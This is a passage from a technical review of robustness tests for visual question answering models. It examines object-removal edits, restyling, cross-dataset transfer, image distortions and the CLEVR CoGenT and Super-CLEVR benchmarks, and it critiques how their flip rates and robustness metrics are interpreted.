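|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasons first | 8.0% | 13.8% |

*Counterfactual Tests* concludes that the editor's traces alone do not explain the effect of removing objects. This is right, and the differences are well outside the margin of error. But the editor also caused quite a few flips when it removed nothing. When the model reasoned first, there were more than half as many of these flips as there were with removal.

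The comparison also understates the problem for invariant edits, because many of the erased objects mattered to the task. If the sentence is "Children running near ducks" and the ducks disappear, the answer ought to change. In the full set of 2,466 items, a language model judged 1,438 of the erased objects to be linked to the task and 1,028 to be irrelevant. The study measures how far an edit moves the model's probabilities p to new values p′ by

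shift = ½ Σ_k |p_k − p′_k|

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. Erasing an irrelevant object produced an average shift of about 0.053 when the model answered at once and 0.119 when it reasoned first. With nothing removed, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.079. Sending an image through the editor therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of erasing an irrelevant object. (The control covers a sample of 500 items and the relevance labels come from a model, so the fraction is approximate.)

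These figures can't simply be subtracted from the 2019 flip rates, because the editor, the task and the model are all different, and a CNN from 2019 may be more or less sensitive to traces than Qwen3.5-9B. The figures still make it likely that some of the flips on IV-VQA, perhaps a large share, would have happened with every object still in place. Other small changes to an image can also flip answers. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) studies vision-language models whose answers flip after subtle changes like those that cameras, image processing and transmission introduce.

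*Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (2020) removes irrelevant objects from the input to a model's reasoning module instead of editing the pixels, so no inpainted patch can affect the answer. It then counts how many answers flip in each direction. SwapMix also leaves the pixels unchanged, but its altered features may not match any real photograph.

### Comparing the three families

On IV-VQA, the CNN+LSTM model flipped its answers more than twice as often as either of the other two models. The comparison with SAAA is more informative because the CNN+LSTM model is SAAA without its attention layers. We would expect SAAA's lower rate if attention gives irrelevant regions low weights, but the lower rate does not prove that attention found the right objects. When Agarwal and colleagues looked at SAAA's attention maps before and after edits, the maps were diffuse and did not explain the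 flips.

SNMN flipped less often than SAAA although it was less accurate, and Agarwal and colleagues call it the most robust of the three models. But retraining SNMN at a lower learning rate reversed the order of the two, so its lower flip rate can't be credited to its modules. The first SNMN, trained at a learning rate of 0.001, flipped on 6.38% of the edits with no overlap, compared with 7.53% for SAAA. That learning rate proved unstable when the researchers later trained the model further, so they trained it again at 0.00025. The new version was slightly more accurate, at 67.7%, but flipped on 8.09% of the same edits.

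SNMN also used different image features from the other two models. SAAA and the CNN+LSTM model used a 14 × 14 grid from one layer of ResNet-152, while SNMN used a 7 × 7 grid from a later layer. Each SNMN cell covers four times the area, which could affect how far an edit spreads through the features. With only one model from each family, there is no way to tell whether the modules, the features or the training produced SNMN's result.

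### Counting after one object disappears

On CV-VQA, a prediction counts as a flip unless it is exactly one less than the same model's prediction for the original image. All three models did badly:

| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the originals | 39.4% | 49.9% | 47.9% |
| All flips | 81.4% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Right to wrong | 28.7% | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Wrong to right | 20.6% | 25.4% | 23.5% |
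| Wrong to wrong | 32.1% | 21.4% | 23.1% |

In one right-to-wrong flip, the models correctly counted the single dog in the picture but failed to answer "0" after the GAN erased it. In a wrong-to-right flip, all three models counted the giraffes correctly only after one was removed. A hypothetical wrong-to-wrong flip would be a model that counts five birds when there are three and still counts five when there are two.

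The table does not support the claim Agarwal and colleagues draw from the overall rates, that in more than 75% of cases a model that could count n objects in the original image could not count n − 1 in the edited one. In about 60% of the flips, or 65% for the CNN+LSTM model, the model had already miscounted the objects in the original.

We can still work out how often a correct count was followed by a wrong one. The correct first counts consist of the right-to-wrong flips and the pairs in which both counts were right. There can't be more pairs of the latter kind than there are pairs without a flip, which for the CNN+LSTM model is 18.6%. So the share of its correct counts that were followed by a wrong one is at least

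28.7 / (28.7 + 18.6) ≈ 61%

The corresponding minimum is 59% for SAAA and 61% for SNMN. The models were therefore bad at this, and there is no sign that attention or modules helped them keep track of a missing object.

Wrong-to-right flips should be interpreted differently here than on IV-VQA. Agarwal and colleagues take them as a sign that counting gets easier once spurious correlations are gone. But a model that answers "2" for three giraffes, and "2" again after one is removed, also goes from wrong to right, and this counts as a flip even though the answer never changed. Since "2" is a very common answer to counting questions in VQA, a model that guesses it often will produce many such flips. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many there were.

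### Pretrained models on the same edited images

Later researchers fine-tuned pretrained transformers on the ordinary VQA v2 training data, then tested them on both sets. Li and colleagues tested UNITER, a transformer that processes words and detected objects together. *Correlation Information Bottleneck* (2022) tested nine such models, including UNITER and BEiT-3, which receives patches of the image instead of detected objects.

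| Model | Results from | Flips on IV-VQA | Flips on CV-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | Agarwal and colleagues | 7.9% | 78.4% |
| SNMN | Agarwal and colleagues | 6.5% | 78.9% |
| UNITER (base size) | Li and colleagues | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| UNITER (base size) | *Correlation Information Bottleneck* | 11.8% | 29.7% |
| BEiT-3 (base size) | *Correlation Information Bottleneck* | 9.1% | 24.1% |

The pretrained models flipped far less often than the models of 2019 on counting questions, but no less often under invariant edits, even though they are much more accurate. Eight of the nine models in *Correlation Information Bottleneck* flipped on between 9% and 13% of the invariant edits, and the ninth, VisualBERT, flipped on 27%. The paper says that models that use patches resist visual changes better than models that use detected objects. That holds for counting, but under invariant edits two of the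 three patch models flipped about as often as most of the models that use detected objects.

The two results for UNITER, nominally the same model, differ by 3.3 points on IV-VQA and by 11 on CV-VQA. This is another reason not to read much into the 1.3-point difference between SNMN and SAAA. It also affects claims of progress. Li and colleagues report a new best result of 6.7% on IV-VQA for a version of UNITER trained with adversarial noise, but they compare it with SAAA's earlier result, and SNMN had already reached 6.5%.

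### Training on the edited images

Agarwal and colleagues also used the edits as training data, but only invariant edits with no overlap. They trained each model further, either on real images alone or on real and edited images together, and compared the results.

With all the questions and all the invariant edits, flips fell from 17.2% to 16.1% for the CNN+LSTM model, from 7.5% to 7.1% for SAAA and from 8.1% to 7.7% for SNMN, relative reductions of about 5–6%. Accuracy fell by one point for SAAA and stayed level or rose slightly for the other two.

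Training on one type of question at a time sometimes worked better. On questions beginning "is this a", the CNN+LSTM model's flips fell by 23%, from 12.7% to 9.8%. On "what color is the" questions, SAAA's flips fell from 7.3% to 6.3% while its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Flips fell for every combination of model and question type, though SAAA's flips on counting questions fell only from 12.8% to 12.6%.

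The effect on CV-VQA was much larger. The table gives the flip rates there, with accuracy on the original images in brackets:

| Model | Real images only | With counting edits | With both kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 83.8% (43.7%) | 50.7% (42.0%) | 59.6% (43.9%) |
| SAAA | 77.7% (50.9%) | 45.9% (50.2%) | 52.7% (50.5%) |
| SNMN | 73.1% (50.7%) | 44.2% (50.0%) | 51.9% (50.6%) |

Counting edits alone reduced flips by about 40%, at a small cost in accuracy. With both kinds of edit the reduction was about 30% and accuracy stayed almost the same. (For SNMN on real images only, the main text of the paper gives 77.1% where its appendix gives 73.1%. The reduction is 33% or 29%, depending on which is correct.)

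This does not show that the models learned to count. The same GAN produced the edited images for both training and testing, and every counting edit adds a patch of inpainted background and lowers the correct count by one. A model could learn to give lower numbers whenever it detects such a patch. That would reduce flips on CV-VQA without changing accuracy on real photographs, which is roughly what happened. Agarwal and colleagues did not test for this. A test would need images from a different editor, or pairs of real photographs that differ by one object. Similarly, training on the invariant edits could make a model more tolerant of the GAN's traces without making it less dependent on surrounding objects.

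Agarwal and colleagues suggested that future work add a loss term that penalizes a model for treating the original and edited images differently. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) tried this with SAAA. Adding such a term reduced flips on IV-VQA from 8.6% to 7.1%, with accuracy steady at about 64%. Giving the term more weight raised the paper's consistency score, which is not simply the share of unchanged answers, from about 95% to as high as 98%, but accuracy fell by 6–7%. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected at these higher weights, since a model can most easily stop reacting to edits by relying less on the image.

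## Changing the style of the image or the dataset

Unlike erasing an object, restyling a photograph changes almost every pixel, but it should leave the objects and the correct answer unchanged, so it is another invariant edit. *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels* (Zhang, Maidment and colleagues, 2021) tested five VQA models on restyled images, then two of them on entirely different datasets. It concluded that neuro-symbolic models cope best with changes in appearance. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the models' ranking depends on the style and on which of two conflicting figures is right.

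### Repainting the images

The restyling method, AdaIN, gives a content image the look of a style image. This normally changes the colors too, so a blue cube could come out red, which would change the correct answer to a question about its color. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues converted the result to a format that stores brightness separately from color, then copied the color values back from the original image. They also limited the strength of the effect and checked by hand, on a small set of images, that colors and answers were preserved.

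Most of the tests use CLEVR's computer-generated scenes. Zhang and colleagues trained five models on the ordinary images and tested them on restyled ones. They class NSCL as neuro-symbolic, and MAC and TbD (a module network) as hybrids of neuro-symbolic and older designs. RelNet, which compares parts of the image in pairs, is one of the older designs, and LXMERT is a pretrained transformer.

| Model | Original images | Restyled images | Restyled images, after training on them |
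|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 98.0% | 59.7% | 95.9% |
| MAC | 93.4% | 62.6% | 88.6% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 36.3% | 95.3% |
| RelNet | 93.7% | 44.8% | 91.4% |
| LXMERT | 94.8% | 58.0% | 91.3% |

All five models trained on the original images lost at least 30 points on the restyled ones. Models trained on restyled images scored 89–96%, two to five points below their scores on the originals, so restyling preserves most of the information needed to answer the questions. The large drop comes from what the first group of models had learned from the original images.

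This doesn't prove that the models relied on texture, as standard image classifiers do. A model that recognized metal only by its shine would fail on restyled images, but a model that relied on shape might also fail if the unfamiliar brushwork disturbed its features. Zhang and colleagues also report no blind score for this test, so we don't know how many of the remaining correct answers came from the question alone.

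Neuro-symbolic models were expected to do well because the steps of a program, such as finding what is left of the cup, don't depend on the look of the image. But the program still needs correct input. If an answer depends on recognizing five things, and the model has an independent 90% chance of recognizing each, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. NSCL's drop to 59.7% could therefore come from fairly modest recognition errors.

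### Two conflicting results for TbD

In a second table, Zhang and colleagues give results for two different styles:

| Model | First style | Second style |
|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 71.0% | 60.6% |
| MAC | 45.9% | 60.9% |
| TbD | 55.7% | 70.4% |
| RelNet | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| LXMERT | 50.6% | 58.0% |

For every model except TbD, the score for the second style is within two points of the restyled score in the first table, so both probably come from the same style. TbD scored 36.3% in one and 70.4% in the other. The paper does not explain the difference, and Zhang and colleagues' slides show only the first style.

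TbD, which has neuro-symbolic features, was the least robust of the five models if the 36.3% figure is right, but the most robust on that style, by more than nine points, if the 70.4% figure is right. Until someone repeats the test, TbD's result can't support the claim that neuro-symbolic models in general are the most robust.

Without TbD, the evidence is mixed. NSCL beat LXMERT by 20 points on the first style but by less than three on the second. MAC was behind LXMERT on the first and slightly ahead on the second. RelNet did worse than these three on both styles, but it has the simplest image processing, with four convolutional layers. MAC and TbD use a pretrained 101-layer ResNet. The models therefore differ in how they extract features as well as how they reason, and either difference could explain the results.

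Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to reword the questions without changing the images. This lowered accuracy to between 49.6% and 53.4% for the four models they could test, about as large a loss as restyling caused. They call LXMERT the most robust to rewording, but it was only half a point ahead of TbD. They couldn't test NSCL because its component that turns questions into programs was not publicly available. That component might well fail on unfamiliar wording, which NSCL's results on restyled images don't test.

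### Adapting to a new style without labels

Suppose we have restyled images and questions but no answers to them. Zhang and colleagues tried to use these to prepare a model for the new style. They started from a method called DANN, which adds a small classifier that tries to tell from an image's features whether the image is an original or restyled. Training improves this classifier but adjusts the feature extractor in the opposite direction, to make the two kinds of image harder to tell apart. The combined loss is

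L = L_answer + λ L_difference

where L_answer is the usual loss on the original images, L_difference measures how far apart the features of the two sets are, and λ sets its weight. Training on both at once was unstable, because the two aims can compete. Some runs collapsed, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that didn't.

Their own method pursues the two aims in separate stages. The first stage trains only the feature extractor, on original and restyled images. An extractor that gave every image the same features would fool the classifier perfectly but be useless for answering questions, so a second loss term keeps the features of the original images close to those from the existing extractor. The second stage freezes the new extractor and trains the VQA model on the original images and their answers.

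| Model | Restyled images | After two-stage adaptation | After fine-tuning on 10% of the labeled restyled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 59.7% | 68.6% | 75.8% |
| MAC | 62.6% | 65.2% | 82.1% |
| TbD | 36.3% | 41.3% | 84.2% |
| RelNet | 44.8% | 47.2% | 77.1% |
| LXMERT | 58.0% | lower than before | 65.9% |

NSCL gained almost nine points, about a quarter of the gain from training on the fully labeled restyled data. The other gains were two to five points, and LXMERT got worse. A small amount of labeled data helped every model much more. *How to Practice VQA on a Resource-limited Target Domain* (Zhang, Hwa and Kovashka) later studied how the value of such methods depends on the amount of labeled and unlabeled data.

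The two-stage method also scored about the same as another one-stage method, moment matching, which aligns simple statistics of the features. With MAC on restyled versions of VQA v2, CLEVR and GQA, the two-stage method scored 42.8%, 46.7% and 38.5%, and moment matching scored 42.6%, 46.6% and 38.6%.

Restyling lowered MAC's accuracy much less on photographs than on CLEVR, from 54.0% to 41.0% on VQA v2 and from 44.6% to 37.3% on GQA. However, the blind LSTM that Goyal and colleagues trained on VQA v2 scored 43.0%, slightly above MAC's 41.0% on the restyled images. These two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that MAC's answers on restyled photographs were no better than answers from the question alone.

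### Measuring the distance between datasets

Real datasets differ in more than style. To measure how much, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of nine datasets, converted them to feature vectors with a ResNet, and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between each pair of datasets. MMD depends on a similarity function, here

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, with σ setting how quickly. If x and x′ are drawn from one dataset and y and y′ from the other, then

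MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The distance is large when images resemble others in their own dataset more than those in the other dataset. Suppose all the images in one dataset had the same features, all those in the other had the same features as each other, and the similarity between the two was 0.4. MMD² would be 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2. If both datasets had identical features, it would be 0. (Zhang and colleagues set this sum equal to MMD rather than its square, so their figures may be squared distances, but the ranking would be the same.)

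They did the same for questions, once with vectors from the language model BERT, which reflect meaning, and once with 20 measures of syntax, such as length and the number of prepositions. These are some of the distances from VQA v2:

| Dataset | Images | Meaning of questions | Syntax of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| VizWiz (photographs by visually impaired people) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
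| VQA Abstract (clip-art scenes) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| CLEVR | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

The figures can be compared only within a column, because each column uses different features. Compared with VQA v2, VQA Abstract has very different images but nearly the same kind of questions, while GQA has similar photographs but questions that are constructed differently.

These distances don't account for the answers. VQA v1 and v2 are almost identical by all three measures, yet models trained on v1 did worse on v2 because v2's answers are more balanced.

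### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Zhang and colleagues trained MAC and LXMERT on VQA v2 and tested them on four other datasets, then did the reverse. All the models chose from the same 1,000 answers. When trained and tested on VQA v2, MAC scored 53.3% and LXMERT 67.6%. The figures in brackets in the table are for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Training → test | MAC | LXMERT |
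|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 → GQA | 32.0% (44.4%) | 50.5% (58.2%) |
| VQA v2 → Visual Genome | 26.2% (33.3%) | 36.7% (41.0%) |
| VQA v2 → VQA Abstract | 33.6% (48.3%) | 34.3% (56.3%) |
| VQA v2 → CLEVR | 29.8% (95.9%) | 31.6% (84.9%) |
| GQA → VQA v2 | 35.6% (53.3%) | 51.5% (67.6%) |
| Visual Genome → VQA v2 | 23.1% (53.3%) | 31.4% (67.6%) |
| VQA Abstract → VQA v2 | 31.7% (53.3%) | 34.6% (67.6%) |
| CLEVR → VQA v2 | 18.7% (53.3%) | 34.8% (67.6%) |

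LXMERT was more accurate than MAC in all eight transfers. It also kept a larger share of the accuracy in brackets in all but the two with VQA Abstract. In those two, its lead was small, and its share was lower only because it scores much higher when trained on the test dataset. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that MAC copes better there because it handles changes in images well.

Many of these scores are too low for us to infer much about understanding. In the earlier comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, giving the most common answer for each question type scored 32.1% on VQA v2. Of the models trained on other datasets, only LXMERT trained on GQA scored much higher.

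The scores are also hard to link to the measured distances. Zhang and colleagues argue that GQA prepares models for VQA v2 better than Visual Genome does because its questions are closer in meaning to those in VQA v2, but the distances, 0.06 and 0.07, hardly differ. A more likely reason is that Visual Genome has no yes/no questions, as *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* points out, so a model trained on it gets no practice with two of the most common answers in VQA v2.

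### Pretraining or architecture

LXMERT differs from MAC in architecture, but it was also pretrained extensively, partly on data from GQA and VQA v2. Zhang and colleagues think pretraining is a likely reason for its lead. They didn't test LXMERT without it, so their results can't show how much of the lead comes from pretraining.

*Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* separates pretraining from architecture more cleanly by training the same transformers, ViLBERT and ALBEF, with and without pretraining on images and text. It tests them across VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz. Pretraining raised accuracy in almost every case, and the largest gains came when the training and test datasets differed. So pretraining can help with transfer when the architecture stays the same, and it probably explains at least part of LXMERT's advantage.

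But pretraining often raised accuracy just as much on the original dataset, so it did not reliably narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. On VQA-CP, pretraining on 4 million images raised the accuracy of an ALBEF model that writes out its answers from 36.6% to 49.2%. The gap between its scores on VQA v2 and VQA-CP shrank only from 24.8 to 21.8 points, and for a version that picks answers from a fixed list, the gap grew slightly, from 23.9 to 25.6. Increasing the pretraining data to 14 million images made little further difference.

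Some of the remaining failures came from the way questions were phrased. In VQA v2, questions with the answer "chair" mostly ask what someone is sitting on, while in GQA they mostly ask what kind of furniture something is. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 answered 48% of the "chair" questions correctly in VQA v2 and 38% in GQA. Scoring answers by exact match also makes transfer look worse than it is, because a model may answer "table" where the new dataset expects "on table". When people judged the answers instead, the gap between datasets shrank but did not disappear.

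### Blur, noise and weather

Cameras and software also change how an image looks. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) applied 14 effects, such as blur, noise and snow, to 3,000 images from VQA v2 and tested ViLT, BLIP, VLE, PNP-VQA and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on them. On average across the effects, five of the six models lost 8–10% of their accuracy, while PNP-VQA, which passes captions from one model to a separate question-answering model, lost 31%.

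PNP-VQA's drop in accuracy is doubtful evidence against modular designs. The model scored 64.8% on clean images and between 42% and 46% under every one of the 14 effects, even a change of brightness that barely affected most of the other models. Because the drop hardly depends on the effect, it suggests that the clean score came from a different setup.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is a larger test of 11 open vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 49 kinds of distortion. On MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark of perception and reasoning, mild glass blur, which shifts pixels locally, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Making the image much darker lowered it by only 1.6 points. The worst distortions, which resampled or warped the image, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

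Saxena and colleagues also measured accuracy without the image, which shows how much the image contributes. Removing it lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models can answer more from the text. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 5.5 points. This drop was smaller than on MMBench, but it was almost half of the image's contribution on MMMU-Pro, compared with about a sixth on MMBench.

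Turning the image upside down and inverting its colors each lowered MMBench scores by about ten points, and Saxena and colleagues count both drops as catastrophic failures. But these changes can alter the correct answer. Inverting the colors of a red car makes it cyan, and turning a picture upside down reverses what is above and below. Since the scoring kept the original answers, some responses marked wrong may have been right. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by preserving the colors.

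The test cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because the model families also differ in their training data. Strong shot noise, a kind of grain, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1. Saxena and colleagues suggest that architectural choices play a decisive role in such differences, but training data may matter just as much. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that vision-language models withstand many common distortions because their training images contain them. The worst distortions on MMBench were also largely the same for all the models.

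There is better evidence that the image encoder matters. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models, which match images with text. In that comparison, the encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. For complete vision-language models, the paper lists the encoder among several factors that vary together, including model size and numerical precision. To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers would have to change the encoder while keeping the language model and training data the same.

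## New combinations and rare objects in synthetic scenes

When a VQA model moves from one set of photographs to another, the pictures, the wording of the questions and the answer frequencies usually change together. Editing a photograph changes less but leaves traces in the image. Computer-generated scenes avoid both problems. A program places each object and sets its appearance, so researchers can render a scene again with one property altered and keep the layout and the questions the same. The program can also compute the correct answers from its complete list of the objects.

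*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known dataset of this kind. Its 100,000 images each show three to ten objects on a plain surface. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, and one of eight colors, which allows 96 kinds. About a million questions, such as "How many red things are there?", come from 90 templates. Each question has a program of simple steps (find the red things, then count them).

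To limit language priors, the generator rejects questions until the answers within each template are about equally common. A blind LSTM therefore does no better than guessing when asked for an object's color (about 12.5%) or shape (about 33%). The balancing is less successful for counting questions, where the blind LSTM scores 42%, and for questions about whether something exists, where it scores 60%, perhaps because nothing in the scene is likely to match a long description such as "large red metal cube".

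### Swapping the colors of cubes and cylinders

CLEVR has a version called CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test). Condition A limits cubes to four of the eight colors (blue, brown, gray and yellow) and cylinders to the other four (cyan, green, purple and red). Condition B swaps the two lists. Spheres can be any color in both. Researchers train models on A and test them on both.

In condition A, a model only has to tell spheres from other objects, because color then distinguishes cubes from cylinders. For example, a red object that isn't a sphere must be a cylinder. This shortcut mislabels every cube and cylinder in condition B.

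Johnson and colleagues tested a stacked attention network, whose accuracy on the color of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in A to 51% in B. Accuracy on the color of spheres stayed about the same, so the images in B were not harder in general. Accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders, which the swap does not change, fell only from 90% to 81%.

### How FiLM uses the question

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, proposed a way for the question to influence the image processing itself. A CNN turns the image into 128 feature maps, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position. A recurrent network similar to an LSTM reads the question and produces two numbers for each map c, a scale γ_c and a shift β_c. The model then changes the map F_c to

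FiLM(F_c) = γ_c F_c + β_c

A large scale γ_c gives the pattern more influence on the answer, and a scale of zero removes any further effect. A map that responds to red surfaces might get a large scale for "How many red things are there?" and a scale near zero for "How many cubes are there?". The 2015 CNN+LSTM model also multiplied image features by numbers computed from the question, but only once, after it had reduced the image to a single vector. FiLM scales the features in four successive blocks of the network, while they still correspond to positions in the image.

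FiLM scored 97.7% on ordinary CLEVR. A CNN+LSTM model that concatenates the image and question vectors scored 52.3%, not far above an LSTM that sees only the question (46.8%). FiLM's scales matter far more than its shifts. When Perez and colleagues replaced the scales in the trained model with their averages over the training set, accuracy fell by 65.4 points. Doing the same to the shifts lowered accuracy by one point.

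### Before and after practice on the new combinations

Researchers trained all the models in the table on condition A, then fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on examples from condition B. IEP is the module network from *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, and TbD is another module network.

| Model | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
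| Stacked attention | 80.3% | 68.7% | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| IEP | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| TbD | 98.8% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 75.6% | 80.8% | 96.9% |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA, fine-tuned on A and B | 99.8% | 63.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

NS-VQA, which runs a symbolic program over a table of recognized objects, was the best model on familiar combinations and the worst on new ones. Its program steps have no learned weights, so they can't have caused the drop. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* found that the network that fills in the table had learned to classify shape by color. With a recognition network trained on ordinary CLEVR, where every shape comes in every color, the same question parser and program steps scored 99.7% on B.

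Fine-tuning on B alone seems to have replaced the shortcut with its opposite. NS-VQA's accuracy on A fell to 64.9%, almost exactly its score on B before fine-tuning. The model did well on both conditions only when the fine-tuning data included both, so that color no longer predicted shape. After fine-tuning on B alone, FiLM and IEP also lost much of their accuracy on A, while TbD kept nearly all of its accuracy there. However, NS-VQA was fine-tuned on 1,000 images from B with every object labeled and no questions, while the other models got 3,000 images and 30,000 questions.

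Yi and colleagues also fixed the problem without any data from B by giving the shape recognizer gray-scale images. The model then scored 98.4% on B, but the designers had to know in advance that color was the misleading cue.

For FiLM, some of the trouble lies on the question side. Perez and colleagues computed the scales and shifts for "How many cyan cubes are there?" by taking those for cyan spheres, adding those for brown cubes and subtracting those for brown spheres. The image network stayed as it was. They could apply the trick to about a third of the questions in B, and accuracy on these rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. The image features must therefore have contained usable information about cyan cubes that the model had not been using. (The trick raises FiLM's overall score on B to 78.8%, the figure that Yi and colleagues quote for it.)

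### Four changes in Super-CLEVR

CoGenT tests one change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, test four separately. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested UNITER.) Their scenes replace CLEVR's shapes with 21 vehicles from five categories, such as a school bus and a dirt bike, whose parts can differ in color from the body. The four factors are:

- Visual complexity. The easy images show plain vehicles, the middle ones add up to three parts with their own color or material, and the hard ones add textures such as stripes. Layouts and questions are the same in all three.
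- Question redundancy. "What color is the large bus behind the cyan car?" contains unnecessary detail if there is only one bus. The three versions have no redundant detail, some, or as much as possible.
- Concept distribution. Shapes, colors and materials are equally common, slightly unequal or very unequal. In the most unequal version, each concept is half as common as the one before it, so the most common of the eight colors makes up about half of all objects and the rarest about 0.4%.
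- Concept compositionality. Shapes and colors combine freely, or each shape has its own typical colors.

Li and colleagues compare FiLM, mDETR, NSCL, NS-VQA and P-NSVQA, a probabilistic version of NS-VQA. *MDETR* (2021) introduced mDETR, a transformer that detects the objects a text describes. mDETR nearly matched NS-VQA on CLEVR without annotated programs. NSCL runs a program over learned object vectors.

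They measure robustness by relative degrade, (a − b)/a, where a is a model's accuracy on the kind of data it trained on and b is its accuracy on another kind. A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative degrade of 25%. For concept distribution, they instead divide the difference in accuracy between common and rare concepts by accuracy on the balanced set.

| Model | Visual complexity | Question redundancy | Concept distribution | Compositionality |
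|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 4.0% (1.7%) | 21.3% (10.7%) | 28.5% (12.4%) | 9.0% (4.5%) |
| mDETR | 9.8% (3.7%) | 19.1% (9.5%) | 36.3% (17.8%) | 9.5% (4.7%) |
| NSCL | 15.6% (5.1%) | 0.9% (0.5%) | 37.4% (18.2%) | 15.4% (7.7%) |
| NS-VQA | 17.5% (7.8%) | 1.7% (0.9%) | 20.9% (10.5%) | 11.4% (5.7%) |
| P-NSVQA | 12.9% (6.2%) | 0.8% (0.4%) | 13.7% (6.9%) | 7.0% (3.5%) |

The first figure in each cell is the published one, which was calculated by adding two losses for each training set instead of averaging them, and by counting a net gain as a loss. The figures in brackets are true average losses, calculated from the published accuracies. With these averages, the four older models keep their order in every column, but P-NSVQA no longer beats NSCL on visual complexity.

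The clearest result is for question redundancy, where the three models that execute a program step by step lose almost no accuracy. The other models lose accuracy mostly when they are trained on highly redundant questions and tested on concise ones. In that case, mDETR falls from 90.4% to 66.3%, while NSCL falls only from 91.2% to 90.3%. Redundant questions describe much of the scene, so a model can learn to use hints that concise questions don't give.

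### Why a small relative loss can mean little

FiLM has the smallest loss under changed visual complexity, but it scores only 53.3% on Super-CLEVR's default images to begin with. A model that makes little use of the image has little to lose when the image changes. A blind model would do best of all on this measure, as it would on IV-VQA. The accuracies behind two of the harshest tests give a better picture:

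| Model | Train easy, test easy | Train easy, test hard | Train unequal, test unequal | Train unequal, test reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 60.0% | 56.0% | 63.0% | 46.7% |
| mDETR | 93.4% | 79.7% | 90.7% | 57.0% |
| NSCL | 95.1% | 76.9% | 91.1% | 55.1% |
| NS-VQA | 95.2% | 73.1% | 92.5% | 71.3% |
| P-NSVQA | 96.8% | 79.8% | 95.3% | 79.7% |

("Reversed" means that the concepts that were rarest in training are the most common in the test.)

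From easy to hard images, FiLM loses 6.7% of its accuracy and NS-VQA loses 23.2%, but NS-VQA is still 17 points more accurate on the hard images, so it is the better choice for them. Comparing mDETR with the older neuro-symbolic models is more meaningful because they start from similar accuracies, and mDETR loses less accuracy than they do.

NS-VQA's advantage on rare concepts is large by either measure. Li and colleagues attribute it to separating recognition from reasoning, which keeps the frequencies of objects from mixing with those of answers. That is plausible, but NS-VQA also trains on labels for every object in the image, so it can learn from a rare bicycle even if no question mentions it. FiLM learns only from questions and answers.

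The models also differ in supervision. mDETR needs annotations linking each phrase in a question to an image region, while NSCL and NS-VQA need programs. Li and colleagues ran most of the tests once, though repeated runs of NS-VQA on the default data varied by only about 0.4 points.

### Rare combinations and a possible mix-up with texture

The compositionality figures are harder to interpret. When NS-VQA trains on freely combined shapes and colors, its accuracy falls from 92.8% to about 78% on test images in which some combinations are more common than others, even though its training set includes every combination. When it trains on either of the two sets with typical colors, it loses less than 2% on any other set. We would expect the opposite if unfamiliar combinations caused the losses.

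Texture may be the explanation. NS-VQA scores 79.7% when it trains on the middle level of visual complexity and tests on the hard one, close to its 78% here. Every other model's scores on these two tests are within a point of each other. The vehicles seem to have been textured in the sets with typical colors but not in the freely combined set, although Li and colleagues describe no such difference. If so, much of the published loss comes from the textures.

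We can avoid the problem by comparing only the two sets with typical colors, training on one and testing on the other. The average loss is 5.8% for FiLM, 5.0% for mDETR, 5.8% for NSCL, 1.2% for NS-VQA and 1.0% for P-NSVQA. Here NS-VQA is far more robust than FiLM and mDETR, although it ranks behind both in the published figures.

The model with the largest loss on CoGenT does surprisingly well here. In CoGenT's training images, the color of any object that isn't a sphere reveals its shape. With 21 vehicles and only eight colors, color can't identify the vehicle, so the recognition network has to learn its shape. Whether a neuro-symbolic model handles new combinations seems to depend on whether its training images require the recognizer to learn color and shape separately.

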